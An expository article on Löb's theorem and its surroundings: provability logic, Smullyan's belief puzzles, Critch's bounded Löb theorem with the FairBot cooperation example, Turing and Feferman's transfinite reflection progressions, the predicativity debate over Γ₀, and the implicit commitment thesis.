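In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about sentences equivalent to their own provability. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence H such that T ⊢ H ↔ □H. Gödel's sentence cannot be provable if T is consistent, but H could apparently be either provable and true or unprovable and false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* describes how Löb settled the question with a more general result:

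If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

Since T ⊢ □H → H, it follows that T proves H.

The proof follows an informal paradox named after the logician Haskell Curry. Let S be the sentence "If S is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose S is true. Then the conditional holds and its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if S is true, Santa Claus exists. But that is S itself, so S is true, and Santa Claus exists.

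Löb's proof replaces "Santa Claus exists" with φ and truth with provability. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L equivalent to □L → φ. D1 to D3 are the three facts about provability given earlier.

| Informal argument | Formal proof | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| S is "If S is true, then Santa Claus exists" | 1. T ⊢ L ↔ (□L → φ) | Diagonal lemma |
| Suppose S is true. Then if S is true, Santa Claus exists | 2. T ⊢ □L → □(□L → φ) | Line 1, D1, D2 |
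| | 3. T ⊢ □L → (□□L → □φ) | Line 2, D2 |
| S is true, by supposition | 4. T ⊢ □L → □□L | D3 |
| So Santa Claus exists | 5. T ⊢ □L → □φ | Lines 3 and 4 |
| | 6. T ⊢ □φ → φ | Hypothesis of the theorem |
| So if S is true, Santa Claus exists | 7. T ⊢ □L → φ | Lines 5 and 6 |
| That is S itself, so S is true | 8. T ⊢ L | Lines 1 and 7 |
| | 9. T ⊢ □L | Line 8, D1 |
| Santa Claus exists | 10. T ⊢ φ | Lines 7 and 9 |

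Line 6 has no counterpart in the informal argument, which uses truth instead of provability. There, φ follows from "φ is true" without a further premise, so the argument would prove anything. To get from □φ to φ, T needs □φ → φ as a separate premise. The paradox therefore becomes a theorem about when T can have that premise.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates the result with the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved at the time. If PA could prove the claim "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable in PA, then it is true", PA would also prove the hypothesis itself, whether or not it was true. This holds even though the claim seems safe, since it does not commit anyone to the hypothesis.

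The second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where φ is ⊥. If T proves Con(T), it proves □⊥ → ⊥, so T proves ⊥ and is inconsistent.

Löb's theorem also follows from the second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T ⊢ □φ → φ, and let U be T + ¬φ. Since U proves ¬φ, it also proves ¬□φ, the formal statement that T does not prove φ. T proves that φ is provable in T exactly when U is inconsistent, and U extends T, so U proves Con(U). By the second incompleteness theorem, U is therefore inconsistent, so T proves φ. *Feferman's Completeness Theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) describes Löb's theorem as a reformulation of the second incompleteness theorem for theories of the form PA + ¬φ.

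Löb's theorem also serves as a method of proof. To prove a sentence θ in PA, it is enough to derive θ in PA from the assumption that PA proves θ. The theorem makes this valid, even though it looks circular.

### Accepting each proof without endorsing them all

Consider a reasoner whose beliefs are the theorems of T. If someone shows it a proof of φ in T, it can check the proof and accept φ. T even proves the corresponding implication for each number n:

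T ⊢ Prf_T(n, ⌜φ⌝) → φ.

For each number n, T can prove the implication "if n codes a proof of φ, then φ". If n does code a proof of φ, T proves φ, and the implication follows. If it doesn't, T can verify that by calculation, and the implication holds because its first part is false. So the reasoner can establish the implication for each potential proof in advance.

T cannot generally prove □φ → φ, which covers all these cases at once. As with Goodstein's theorem, T proves every instance, and can even prove that it does so, but does not prove the generalisation. The reasoner therefore accepts any proof it is shown but cannot endorse the rule that its proofs are reliable. This matters in practice when it must rely on proofs it has not seen, including those a successor might find later.

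Suppose a theory proved □φ → φ ("if φ is provable, then φ") for every φ. By Löb's theorem, it would then prove every φ, so it would be inconsistent.

The reasoner can adopt uniform reflection for T as new axioms. The resulting theory T′ is sound if T is, and it proves that T's theorems are true, one sentence or formula at a time. But T′ has more theorems than T, and Löb's theorem also applies to T′, so T′ does not prove reflection for itself. The reasoner can then add reflection for T′, and can keep extending the theory this way even past all the finite stages.

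### The logic of provability

The proof of Löb's theorem uses only a few general properties of □. Logicians have collected these into a system called GL, after Gödel and Löb. Its formulas contain letters for sentences, the usual "not", "and" and "if", and □. GL has these axioms and rules:

- all tautologies, that is, formulas true by virtue of "not", "and" and "if" alone;
- □(A → B) → (□A → □B);
- □(□A → A) → □A, which is Löb's theorem as a statement inside the system;
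- modus ponens, and the rule that if A is a theorem, so is □A.

D3 is not on the list because it follows from the other axioms. The system excludes reflection because it would lead to a contradiction. If □⊥ → ⊥ were a theorem, then □(□⊥ → ⊥) would be one too, and Löb's axiom would give □⊥. From □⊥ and □⊥ → ⊥, the system would then prove ⊥.

We apply GL to arithmetic by assigning an arithmetical sentence to each letter and reading □ as "PA proves". Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL is complete for this reading. As Arbital's *Provability logic* states the theorem, GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves the result of every such assignment. GL therefore includes every general law of this kind that PA can prove. A program can decide whether GL proves a formula, but no program can decide for every arithmetical sentence whether PA proves it.

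Solovay also described the formulas that are true under every assignment, whether or not PA can prove them. They are the formulas that can be derived from the theorems of GL and all formulas of the form □A → A, using modus ponens as the only rule. Reflection is therefore always true of PA, although PA cannot prove it in general. Adding the rule that derives □A from A would make the system inconsistent, because the system could then derive that PA proves reflection.

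GL also provides a way to remove the self-reference from many sentences. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved in 1975 that if every occurrence of p in a formula A(p) lies inside a □, there is a formula B without p such that B is equivalent to A(B). All such formulas B are provably equivalent, and a program can find one.

| p is equivalent to | Solution without self-reference |
|---|---|
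| Its own unprovability, ¬□p (Gödel) | ¬□⊥, the consistency statement |
| Its own provability, □p (Henkin) | Any theorem, such as ¬⊥ |
| Its own refutability, □¬p | □⊥, the inconsistency statement |
| □p → q (Löb) | □q → q, reflection for q |

The sentence L in Löb's proof is therefore equivalent to the reflection instance □φ → φ, even though the diagonal lemma builds L as a statement about itself.

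### Reasoners who believe in their own consistency

In *Forever Undecided* (1987), the logician Raymond Smullyan restated these results as puzzles about belief. He replaced theories that prove sentences with people who believe propositions. A reasoner of type 1 believes all tautologies, and believes Y whenever she believes both X and "if X then Y".

A reasoner of type 4 has three further properties, which correspond to D1 to D3. First, whenever she believes X, she believes that she believes X. Second, she believes that if she believes both X and "if X then Y", she also believes Y. Third, she believes every instance of the first property.

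Suppose such a reasoner visits an island where knights make only true statements and knaves make only false ones, and she believes that everyone there is one or the other. A native tells her: "You will never believe that I am a knight." She therefore believes that he is a knight if and only if she will never believe he is one. Suppose she also believes that she is consistent. She can then reason as follows:

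1. If I ever believe he is a knight, I will believe that I believe it.
2. I will also believe his statement, so I will believe that I do not believe he is a knight.
3. My beliefs would then be inconsistent, but I am consistent, so I will never believe he is a knight.
4. His statement is therefore true, and he is a knight.

She now believes he is a knight and is aware that she believes it. But she also concludes that if he is a knight, she does not believe he is, so her beliefs are inconsistent. They may have been consistent before she reached this conclusion. If she had not believed that she was consistent, she could not have taken step 3, and the argument would have stopped there.

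The native's remark serves the same purpose as the diagonal lemma, giving the reasoner a sentence equivalent to her not believing it. A reasoner who can always find such self-referential sentences is called reflexive. Löb's theorem then implies that a reflexive reasoner of type 4 is "modest", meaning that she believes "if I believe X, then X is true" only if she already believes X. In some cases, this leads a belief to make itself true. For example, if a patient of this kind believes that she will recover if she believes she will, then she believes she will recover.

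Smullyan's conclusions depend on the reasoner drawing every relevant inference. He pointed out that a visitor with no reasoning ability might find the native's remark interesting and walk away, and no paradox would arise. Real people and computers fall between these two cases, since they can carry out some proofs but have limited time and memory.

### Limits on the length of proofs

Let □ₖφ mean that φ has a proof in T of at most k symbols. For any particular k and φ, T does prove □ₖφ → φ, because only finitely many proofs are that short and T can check them all. If one of them proves φ, T proves φ and hence the implication. If none does, T proves ¬□ₖφ, which also gives the implication.

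A limit on length therefore removes the obstacle for any fixed k, but the proof that establishes this may be much longer than k. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a program that searches for a proof, of at most k symbols, that it will output D. The program outputs C if it finds one and D otherwise. In a sound theory the search must fail, because success would make the proved statement false. The program therefore outputs D, but no proof of at most k symbols shows that it will. A theory strong enough to reproduce the whole search can prove it with a longer proof.

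The same problem affects consistency. For each n, T can prove that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that any proof of this statement in T has at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε above 0. Duclaux and colleagues call it an open question whether T always has a proof of about n symbols.

Critch's theorem concerns a single argument that covers every limit. Let p(k) be a formula about the number k, and let f(k) be the length allowed for proofs of p(k). Under the assumptions below, he showed:

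If T ⊢ "for every k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k)", then for some number m, T ⊢ "for every k > m, p(k)".

If p does not depend on k, this gives the original Löb's theorem, because every proof fits within the limit once k is large enough. In the new cases, p(k) is about something also limited by k, such as a program.

Critch assumes that T can represent every computable function, can write the number k in about log k symbols, and allows abbreviations in proofs. He also needs a computable function E that limits how many symbols T needs to verify a proof. If φ has a proof of k symbols, T must be able to prove □ₖφ in at most E(k) symbols, and T must also be able to prove a corresponding version of D3. The allowed length f(k) must grow faster than E(c·log k) for every constant c. Critch expected E to be roughly linear for practical proof systems, in which case f only has to grow faster than log k.

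The proof follows Löb's but also tracks proof lengths. The diagonal lemma gives a formula ψ(k) equivalent to □_g(k) ψ(k) → p(k), where the limit g(k) is somewhat smaller than f(k). Lines 2 to 8 of Löb's proof then yield a single proof of ψ(k) for all large k. Applying that proof to a particular k mostly adds the symbols needed to write k, about log k of them. For large k the resulting proof fits within g(k), so □_g(k) ψ(k) holds and p(k) follows.

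Critch applied this to a program he called FairBot, which plays a game in which each player either cooperates or defects. FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that the opponent will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. Let p(k) be "FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy". FairBot's code guarantees that if p(k) has a proof within the limit, p(k) is true. By the bounded theorem, both copies therefore cooperate when k is large enough, even though each copy's search might seem to need the other's to succeed first. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists to predict the outcome, and reported that all of them either predicted the wrong one or gave an invalid argument for the right one.

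Duclaux and colleagues restated the theorem for a specific theory, PA with an extra axiom for the two possible moves. If T proves that □ₖp(k) → p(k) holds for all k above some number, then p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols for every large enough k. Their version does not need abbreviations. Instead of assuming that the work of verifying a proof grows linearly with the proof's length, they proved that it is bounded by a polynomial of degree 16. This bound is enough because the argument verifies only proofs whose length is at most a power of log k, and any fixed power of log k is eventually much smaller than k. They checked the result in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, in a development of about 159,000 lines.

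Neither version gives a practical value for "large enough". With logarithms to base 2, (log k)¹⁶ stays below k only once k exceeds about 2¹⁰⁸, and no computer could write out a proof of that many symbols. Verifying a proof may take far less work than the proved bound, and if that work grows almost linearly with the proof's length, as Critch expected, the effect could appear at much shorter lengths.

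## How far the repetition can be carried past the finite stages

The theory PA_ω combines all the finite stages. Adding its consistency statement gives stage ω + 1. Repeating the step gives ω + 2, and so on through ω·2, ω² and beyond. In *Systems of logic based on ordinals* (1939), Turing asked whether every problem can be solved at some stage of such a sequence. He added in a footnote that the situation is "not quite so simple", because the later stages depend on how one describes them.

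### Naming the stages

A progression is a sequence of theories indexed by ordinals. Every ordinal is 0, or comes immediately after another ordinal, or is a limit such as ω, which has infinitely many ordinals below it and none immediately before it. Three rules therefore seem to cover every stage:

- Stage 0 is PA.
- Stage α + 1 is stage α plus the statement that stage α is consistent.
- Stage λ, if λ is a limit, has the axioms of all the stages before it.

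As Walsh points out, these rules do not determine stage ω + 1. Each finite stage adds one sentence to a list that the rules already specify. But many different programs can list the axioms of stage ω, and the sentences that use these programs to express "stage ω is consistent" need not be provably equivalent.

The later stages therefore need an index that includes a program. Stephen Kleene's system of ordinal notations uses numbers that code such programs:

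- The ordinal 0 has a notation.
- If a is a notation for α, then suc(a) is a notation for α + 1.
- If e is a program that outputs notations e(0), e(1), e(2) and so on, each for a later ordinal on the same path, then lim(e) is a notation for their limit.

Each finite ordinal has one notation, but ω has infinitely many, because infinitely many programs output the notations for 0, 1, 2 and so on.

Let T_a be the theory at notation a. A program can list the axioms of T_a by working back through the notation. If PA is sound, T_a is sound for every genuine notation a. But the program also accepts numbers that are not notations, and no program can always tell the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* gives an example. A program can refer to its own code, much as a sentence can by the diagonal lemma, so there is a program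 e whose first output is suc(lim(e)). T_lim(e) then includes T_suc(lim(e)), which has the consistency of T_lim(e) as an axiom. This means T_lim(e) proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent.

### Turing's completeness theorem

Turing proved that for every true Π1 sentence θ, there is a notation for ω + 1 whose theory proves θ. The proof uses a program that goes wrong in the way just described, but only if θ is false.

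Let θ be "every number passes a certain check". Given n, the program e runs the check on the numbers from 0 to n. If they all pass, it outputs the notation for n. If any fails, it outputs suc(lim(e)).

1. If θ is true, e outputs the notations for 0, 1, 2 and so on. So lim(e) is a notation for ω, and T_lim(e) has the same axioms as PA_ω.
2. If θ is false, e outputs suc(lim(e)) from the first failure onwards, so T_lim(e) is inconsistent.
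3. PA can carry out the argument in line 2, so PA proves that if T_lim(e) is consistent, θ is true.
4. T_suc(lim(e)) has the consistency of T_lim(e) as an axiom, so it proves θ.

If θ is true, suc(lim(e)) is a notation for ω + 1, which proves the theorem.

This proof doesn't use the consistency statements for the finite stages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an odd description of PA would work as well. The description could give PA's axioms as "the usual ones and, if some number fails the check, also 0 = 1". If θ is true, this describes PA correctly. PA can prove that if the theory described this way is consistent, then θ is true. Turing needed to go past ω only because ω is the first ordinal with more than one notation.

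The theorem therefore gives no way to find out whether θ is true. The program e is easy to construct from θ, so anyone can write down suc(lim(e)) without knowing whether θ is true. But trusting T_suc(lim(e)) requires knowing that lim(e) is a notation, which it is only if θ is true. Turing called the completeness theorem "of no value" for this reason. His example was Fermat's last theorem, which was then unproved. His method would yield a proof if Fermat's theorem was true, but "the truth of the theorem would really be assumed" in accepting the notation. He had hoped that the only non-mechanical step in a proof would be recognising that something is a notation. The completeness theorem achieves this, but that step can be as hard as the original problem.

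No single genuine notation a gives a theory T_a that proves every true Π1 sentence. T_a is consistent and has computably enumerable axioms, so it cannot prove its own consistency statement, which is a true Π1 sentence. Using a program that lists many genuine notations still leaves some true Π1 sentence unproved, because the theorems of their theories together form one computable list of truths, and Post's construction gives a true Π1 sentence missing from it.

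### Beyond Π1 sentences

Arithmetic also contains more complex sentences. A Π2 sentence has the form "for every x there is a y that passes a certain check", and a Π3 sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that every z passes a certain check". Each further switch between "every" and "there is" raises the number by one. Goodstein's theorem is that for every starting number there is a step at which the sequence reaches 0, so it is a Π2 sentence.

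Turing worked with a progression that adds a form of local reflection, the scheme □φ → φ, at each stage. One of his main aims was to show that the progression proves every true Π2 sentence. Pakhomov and colleagues attribute to him the stronger conjecture that local reflection eventually proves every true arithmetical sentence, and say that Solomon Feferman refuted it in 1962.

Iterating local reflection from PA never proves Goodstein's theorem, whatever notations one uses. Every instance of local reflection for a theory already follows from that theory plus the true Π1 sentences, and limit stages only combine earlier ones. Everything proved at any stage therefore follows from PA plus all true Π1 sentences, which together do not prove Goodstein's theorem.

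Uniform reflection also covers formulas with a number variable. Feferman (1962), in *Transfinite recursive progressions of axiomatic theories*, proved that when each stage adds uniform reflection for the earlier ones, every true arithmetical sentence is provable at some notation. He needed only ordinals below ω^(ω^(ω+1)). Like Turing, he described theories in an artificial way that is correct only if the sentence to be proved is true, but his construction was much more intricate.

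### A shorter proof and the exact number of stages

Pakhomov and colleagues gave a simpler proof that makes clear where it uses the truth of the sentence. They index the stages by the elements of a computable ordering L instead of by Kleene's notations. PA must be able to prove that L is a linear ordering, but it need not prove that L is a well-ordering, meaning that L has no infinite descending sequence. For a true sentence φ, the proof has three steps.

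Suppose φ is "for every x there is a y such that for every z, R(x, y, z)", where R is a mechanical check. A refutation of φ consists of a number x and, for every y, a number z for which R fails. A program can list the finite attempts at a refutation, each giving x and the values of z for the first few y. These attempts form a tree in which each one branches into its extensions, and the tree has an infinite branch exactly when φ is false. The program turns the tree into a linear ordering, L, by placing each attempt after all its extensions. An infinite branch then becomes an infinite descending sequence, so L is a well-ordering exactly when φ is true.

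PA cannot express "L is a well-ordering", because that is a statement about all sets of numbers. The theory ACA₀ can, because it extends PA with sets defined by arithmetical formulas. ACA₀ proves that φ holds if and only if L is a well-ordering. ACA₀ plus "L is a well-ordering" proves the same sentences about numbers alone as PA plus the scheme of transfinite induction along L, so PA plus this scheme proves φ.

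**Reflection yields the induction.** If the stage for b proves, for each c before b, that induction holds up to c, then a later stage can conclude by uniform reflection that induction holds up to every c before b. Induction up to b follows. To prove this for all stages at once, Pakhomov and colleagues use Löb's theorem, which lets them assume that PA proves the claim they are trying to prove. This step works for every L that PA proves is a linear ordering, even one that is not a well-ordering. One extra final stage gives induction along all of L, and therefore φ.

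Only the first step depends on whether φ is true. If φ is false, the construction still gives theories that prove φ, but the ordering has an infinite descending sequence and the theories are unsound.

To find how many stages are necessary, Pakhomov and colleagues replaced the first step with a 1990 theorem by Christopher Ash and Julia Knight. For each Π(2n+1) sentence, the theorem gives a computable ordering that has order type ω^n if the sentence is true. If the sentence is false, the ordering contains a copy of the rational numbers in their usual order, and so has infinite descending sequences. With the extra stage, every true Π(2n+1) sentence is provable along an ordering of type ω^n + 1.

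This bound is sharp, because for each n ≥ 1 some true Π(2n) sentence is not provable along any such ordering of type ω^n or less. For n = 1, this means that ω + 1 stages are enough for all true Π2 and Π3 sentences, but ω stages are not enough for all the Π2 ones.

| True sentences | Order type that is enough for computable orderings | Order type that is enough for Kleene's notations |
|---|---|---|
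| Π1 | 2 | ω + 1 |
| Π3 | ω + 1 | ω² + 1 |
| Π5 | ω² + 1 | ω³ + 1 |
| Π(2n+1) | ω^n + 1 | ω^(n+1) + 1 |

Kleene's notations need more stages because they allow fewer artificial descriptions. A program can work out from a notation which elements are limits and which element comes next, but it can't always do this from an arbitrary computable ordering. Even so, every true arithmetical sentence has a proof at some notation for an ordinal below ω^ω. This bound is much smaller than Feferman's, and no smaller bound works for every true sentence.

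### Natural and rigged notations

Turing considered ranking theorems by "depth", with a theorem that needs a larger ordinal counting as deeper. He noted that this assumes the choice of notation makes no difference. His completeness theorem puts every true Π1 sentence at ω + 1 or earlier, so the ranking would hardly distinguish between them. Pakhomov and colleagues regard Feferman's theorem as a negative result for the same reason.

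Ranking works much better with a standard system of notations fixed in advance. *Transfinite Progressions* (Franzén 2004) contrasts this approach, which Ulf Schmerl and Lev Beklemishev developed, with Turing and Feferman's. For ordinals below ε₀, the standard system represents each ordinal as a sum of powers of ω, as in the proof of Goodstein's theorem.

Freund's *A note on iterated consistency and infinite proofs* (2017) gives a new proof of one of Schmerl's results about repeatedly adding consistency statements to primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), which has much weaker induction than PA. The stages below ε₀ together prove exactly the same Π1 sentences as PA. PA + Con(PA) corresponds to ε₀·2 on this scale, so adding one consistency statement to PA corresponds to another ε₀ steps from PRA.

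The scale also shows how much stronger reflection is than consistency. Schmerl proved that, starting from PRA, adding uniform reflection for Π2 formulas α times gives the same Π1 theorems as adding consistency ω^α times. One such reflection step therefore gives the same Π1 theorems as ω consistency steps, and two give the same as ω² consistency steps.

However, there is no accepted definition of a natural notation. Walsh describes two results that show why one would be useful. Kreisel proved that any reasonable theory can be proved consistent by induction along some artificial description of ω. Beklemishev proved that for any reasonable theory and any computable ordinal, however large, induction along some description of the ordinal does not prove the theory consistent. In both results, the description matters much more than the size of the ordinal. The standard notations avoid these problems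 in practice, but nobody has found a mathematical property that separates them from the artificial ones.

### Moving only to stages already proved well-ordered

Kreisel proposed a restriction that does not require a definition of "natural". A reasoner may move to the stage for a notation a only after proving, at a stage it has already reached, that a describes a well-ordering. Logicians call the result an autonomous progression. The restriction blocks Turing's trick because the reasoner would have to prove that lim(e) describes a well-ordering before using T_suc(lim(e)), and it could prove that only if it could already prove θ.

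Kreisel intended autonomous progressions to model predicativism, a view of mathematics that Henri Poincaré, Bertrand Russell and Hermann Weyl developed in response to the paradoxes of set theory. Predicativists accept the natural numbers but reject any definition of a set of numbers that refers to all sets of numbers, including the one being defined. The theories in such a progression are therefore about sets of numbers as well as numbers. The first might be ACA₀, and each later one adds uniform reflection for the earlier ones.

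Feferman and Kurt Schütte independently determined in the 1960s how far such a reasoner can go. The limit is an ordinal called Γ₀, which is far larger than ε₀. To describe it, let V₀(β) be ω^β, and let each later function V_α list in order the ordinals that all the earlier functions leave unchanged. V₁(0) is then ε₀, the first ordinal for which ω^α = α. Weaver (2018), in *Predicative well-ordering*, describes the reasoner's progress as a sequence:

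γ₁ = ε₀, and γₙ₊₁ = V_γₙ(0).

Γ₀ is the limit of this sequence. A reasoner that has reached γₙ can prove that γₙ₊₁ is well-ordered and then move up to it, so it can reach any ordinal below Γ₀ in finitely many moves. But no theory at a stage below Γ₀ proves that Γ₀ is well-ordered, so the reasoner can never reach Γ₀. Many logicians therefore call Γ₀ the ordinal of predicativity.

### Weaver's objection

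In *Predicativity beyond Gamma_0* (2005), the mathematician Nik Weaver argued that no coherent position would lead someone to accept every ordinal below Γ₀ but not Γ₀ itself. The step from γₙ to γₙ₊₁ is essentially the same for every n. A reasoner who understands the step and accepts ordinary induction should be able to conclude that every γₙ is well-ordered, and therefore that Γ₀ is too. Weaver credits the logician William Howard with a similar earlier point.

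The argument depends on the difference between a rule and a general principle. Let S_a be the theory at stage a.

- **Rule:** after proving that a is well-ordered and that S_a proves A, infer A.
- **General principle:** for every a, if a is well-ordered and S_a proves A, then A.

The autonomous progression uses only the rule. The general principle is enough to prove that Γ₀ is well-ordered, so anyone who defends Γ₀ as the limit must explain why the reasoner accepts every use of the rule but not the general principle.

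Weaver also argued that a predicativist isn't entitled to the rule. The reasoner proves that a is well-ordered by showing that induction up to a holds for sets of numbers, but to conclude that S_a is sound, it needs induction for the property "S_b is sound". In ordinary mathematics one would apply induction to the set of all b with this property. Predicativists generally cannot form that set, because defining it would involve referring to all sets of numbers. If Weaver is right, this reasoning would not even justify the steps below Γ₀.

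Kreisel had already offered a reason to reject the general principle: it relies on the concept of predicative proof, which is not itself part of predicative mathematics. Weaver replied that the same would be true of every use of the rule, and that similar reasoning would rule out accepting modus ponens as a general principle.

The objection led to a long debate on a mailing list for logicians in 2006. Koskensilta (2006), in *"Refutation" of the Feferman-Schutte analysis of predicativism*, answered that Feferman and Schütte only need the rule to describe correctly what the reasoner accepts, and the reasoner does not have to accept that description. People who understand well-founded trees in general can see that all the steps follow one pattern, but that understanding uses concepts a predicativist rejects. Similarly, a person might always accept B after accepting A and "if A then B" without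 accepting a general statement of modus ponens.

Tait (2006), in *Nik Weaver's conceptualism and the correctness of the Schütte-Feferman analysis*, agreed that a view of mathematics can validate every deduction in a system without validating the statement that all of them are valid. This is a good answer to the claim that Γ₀ cannot be a limit. A reasoner whose beliefs are the theorems of a consistent theory is already in this position, since it accepts each proof but cannot prove that its proofs are reliable in general.

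It does not answer Weaver's objection to the rule, as Tait recognised. In his version of the problem, each theory refers only to sets up to some level of complexity, so a proof that an ordering is a well-ordering excludes only descending sequences up to that level. But introducing the next level of sets seems to require excluding all descending sequences. Tait thought nobody had really answered this question.

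Feferman later developed three accounts of predicativity that do not use ordinals, and all of them give Γ₀. Weaver argued that these systems have similar defects, which would weaken the support their agreement gives Γ₀. In *Poincaré–Weyl's predicativity* (2024), Avron agrees, arguing that each account gets Γ₀ only by restricting its own principles without justification. He constructs a set theory, which he considers predicative, that can define Γ₀ and much larger ordinals. He acknowledges that logicians almost universally accept Γ₀ and have mostly ignored Weaver's criticism.

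Weaver proposes using truth predicates instead of the disputed rule. PA cannot define truth for its own sentences, but one can add a predicate for their truth, then another for truth in the extended language, and so on. *Hierarchies of Tarskian truth predicates* (2022) shows that one such construction proves induction up to every ordinal below Γ₀ after ω steps, and goes beyond Γ₀ at the next step.

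A reasoner that accepted the general principle, or Weaver's truth predicates, would get past Γ₀, but its theory would still be incomplete, because Gödel's construction applies to any computable list of truths. Weaver expects predicative reasoning to fall short of the Bachmann–Howard ordinal, which is larger than Γ₀, but suspects that such reasoning may have no exact limit.

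## Whether a reasoner is entitled to add the consistency of its own axioms

Most mathematicians who accept PA would also readily accept Con(PA), although PA doesn't prove it. Philosophers disagree about what entitles mathematicians to accept it. One answer is that anyone who accepts a theory is already committed to its consistency. The question also matters to an older dispute about whether human minds can do something that no machine can. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose both concluded that they can, arguing that people can always go from accepting a theory to accepting its consistency and a machine cannot.

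### The implicit commitment thesis

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel said that a person contradicts himself if he claims both that a fixed list of axioms and rules is certainly correct and that it contains all of mathematics. Anyone who perceives that the axioms are correct also perceives that they are consistent, and the axioms do not prove their own consistency. Horsten, in *Reflection in the Mathematical Sciences*, traces how later logicians developed this idea. In 1960, for example, John Myhill argued that people who make their methods of proof explicit thereby commit themselves to the claim that those methods cannot prove 0 = 1.

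The philosopher Walter Dean named this idea the implicit commitment thesis in *Arithmetical Reflection and the Provability of Soundness* (2015). In his formulation, anyone who accepts the axioms of T is thereby also committed to further statements in T's language that T can neither prove nor refute. For consistency, the reasoning is roughly as follows:

1. A person accepts T, under a description of its axioms and rules that she recognises as her own.
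2. To accept T is to believe that its axioms are true and that its rules lead only from truths to truths.
3. She is therefore committed to the truth of everything T proves, and so to the claim that T does not prove 0 = 1.
4. Con(T) expresses that claim in arithmetic.
5. She is therefore committed to Con(T).

The same reasoning with any sentence φ in place of 0 = 1 gives the reflection principle □φ → φ.

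Line 4 is safe if Prov_T directly transcribes the description in line 1. Line 2 is less secure, because "accepting" T could mean something weaker, such as being willing to assert whatever T proves. Horsten reports Jeffrey Ketland's point that this willingness corresponds to a rule that allows one to infer φ after proving □φ. Adding the rule to PA produces no new theorems, because if PA proves that φ is provable, φ has a proof. The implication □φ → φ is stronger, since one can use it without having proved □φ. Someone could therefore be willing to assert every theorem of PA and still have no view about Con(PA).

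Feferman made the bolder claim that a person who accepts a theory ought to accept what is implicit in it "on the same fundamental grounds", which Horsten takes to mean without any further reasons. Feferman was referring to uniform reflection rather than consistency, and he thought the step could be repeated. On his view, anyone who accepts PA is already committed to Goodstein's theorem, which PA cannot prove. This is surprising because a stronger theory would normally need stronger support. Feferman said little about why this case should be different, beyond remarking in 1962 that a reflection principle expresses "a certain trust" in the earlier axioms.

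### Arguments from truth and from certainty

The most familiar argument for reflection is by induction on the length of proofs. The axioms are true, and each rule preserves truth, so every line of every proof is true. The argument requires adding a truth predicate to PA, with axioms such as "a conjunction is true if and only if both its parts are", and allowing induction for formulas that contain the predicate. The resulting theory proves uniform reflection for PA.

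Brauer's *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (2022) points out that this argument does not really support the thesis, because it makes the commitment to reflection an explicit consequence of PA together with the axioms for truth. The question is then what justifies those axioms.

Brauer's own argument uses certainty instead of truth. He calls a person mathematically certain of a statement if she has no mathematical grounds for doubting it. Philosophical doubts, for example about whether numbers exist, do not count. His argument has two premises:

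- It is mathematically certain that if the axioms of S hold and S proves φ, then φ.
- If an implication and its first part are both mathematically certain, so is its second part.

So anyone who is certain of the axioms of S can also be certain of □φ → φ, where □ now means provability in S. Brauer gives Robinson arithmetic, Q, as an example of a theory beyond mathematical doubt.

Q cannot prove every instance of the first premise. Q proves its own axioms, so it would then also prove local reflection for itself, which no consistent theory can do. Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, gives a short proof that needs only D1, so it covers even a theory as weak as Q. A theory that proved local reflection for itself would prove □G → G for its own Gödel sentence G. Since it also proves □G → ¬G, it would prove ¬□G, hence G, hence □G, which is a contradiction. A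 person who is certain of Q and of the first premise is therefore certain of something that Q does not prove, though PA does prove it, so believing it is hardly reckless.

The argument also doesn't extend easily to beliefs that fall short of certainty, for a reason Brauer credits to an anonymous referee. If justification passed from axioms to whatever they prove, anyone justified in believing an inconsistent theory would also be justified in believing 0 = 1. Nobody is justified in believing that, so nobody could be justified in believing an inconsistent theory. That seems too strict, because Gottlob Frege had serious reasons for the axioms from which he hoped to derive arithmetic, even though Bertrand Russell showed in 1902 that they were inconsistent.

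### Reasons for accepting a theory that stop short of reflection

Dean argued that some coherent positions support a theory but nothing beyond it, and he called such theories epistemically stable. If any exist, the thesis is false, because someone could accept the theory for those reasons and refuse reflection without making a mistake.

His first example is finitism, as William Tait analysed it in 1981. A finitist starts from the idea of a finite sequence and accepts only functions she can build by repeating simpler operations. Tait argued that these are the primitive recursive functions, roughly those computable by a program that fixes the number of repetitions of each loop before the loop starts. The corresponding theory is primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA).

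Reflection would take the finitist far beyond this. Elementary arithmetic is weaker than PRA and has very limited induction. *The Implicit Commitment for Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core*, by Carlo Nicolai and Mario Piazza, recalls that adding uniform reflection for elementary arithmetic to the theory itself yields the full induction scheme of PA. A finitist who had to accept even this instance of reflection would therefore no longer be a finitist.

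The second example is Daniel Isaacson's view that PA contains exactly the arithmetical truths that people can perceive directly from their grasp of the natural numbers. Con(PA) is also true, but seeing this requires the concepts of proof and consistency, which are not part of that grasp. Seeing that Goodstein's theorem is true similarly requires the concept of infinite ordinals. So someone could accept PA because of her understanding of numbers, and this would give her no reason to accept Con(PA).

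Brauer replies that the finitist doesn't satisfy line 1 of the argument. She can accept each axiom of PRA as she comes to it, but stating that all of them are correct requires a general notion of function that she lacks, so there is no description under which she accepts PRA as a whole. He concedes more to Isaacson. A creature could understand numbers well enough to accept PA without having a general concept of proof, and such a creature would not be committed to reflection. Brauer therefore restricts the thesis to those who have the concept. He thinks the restricted thesis is enough for people, since undergraduates learn the concept every year.

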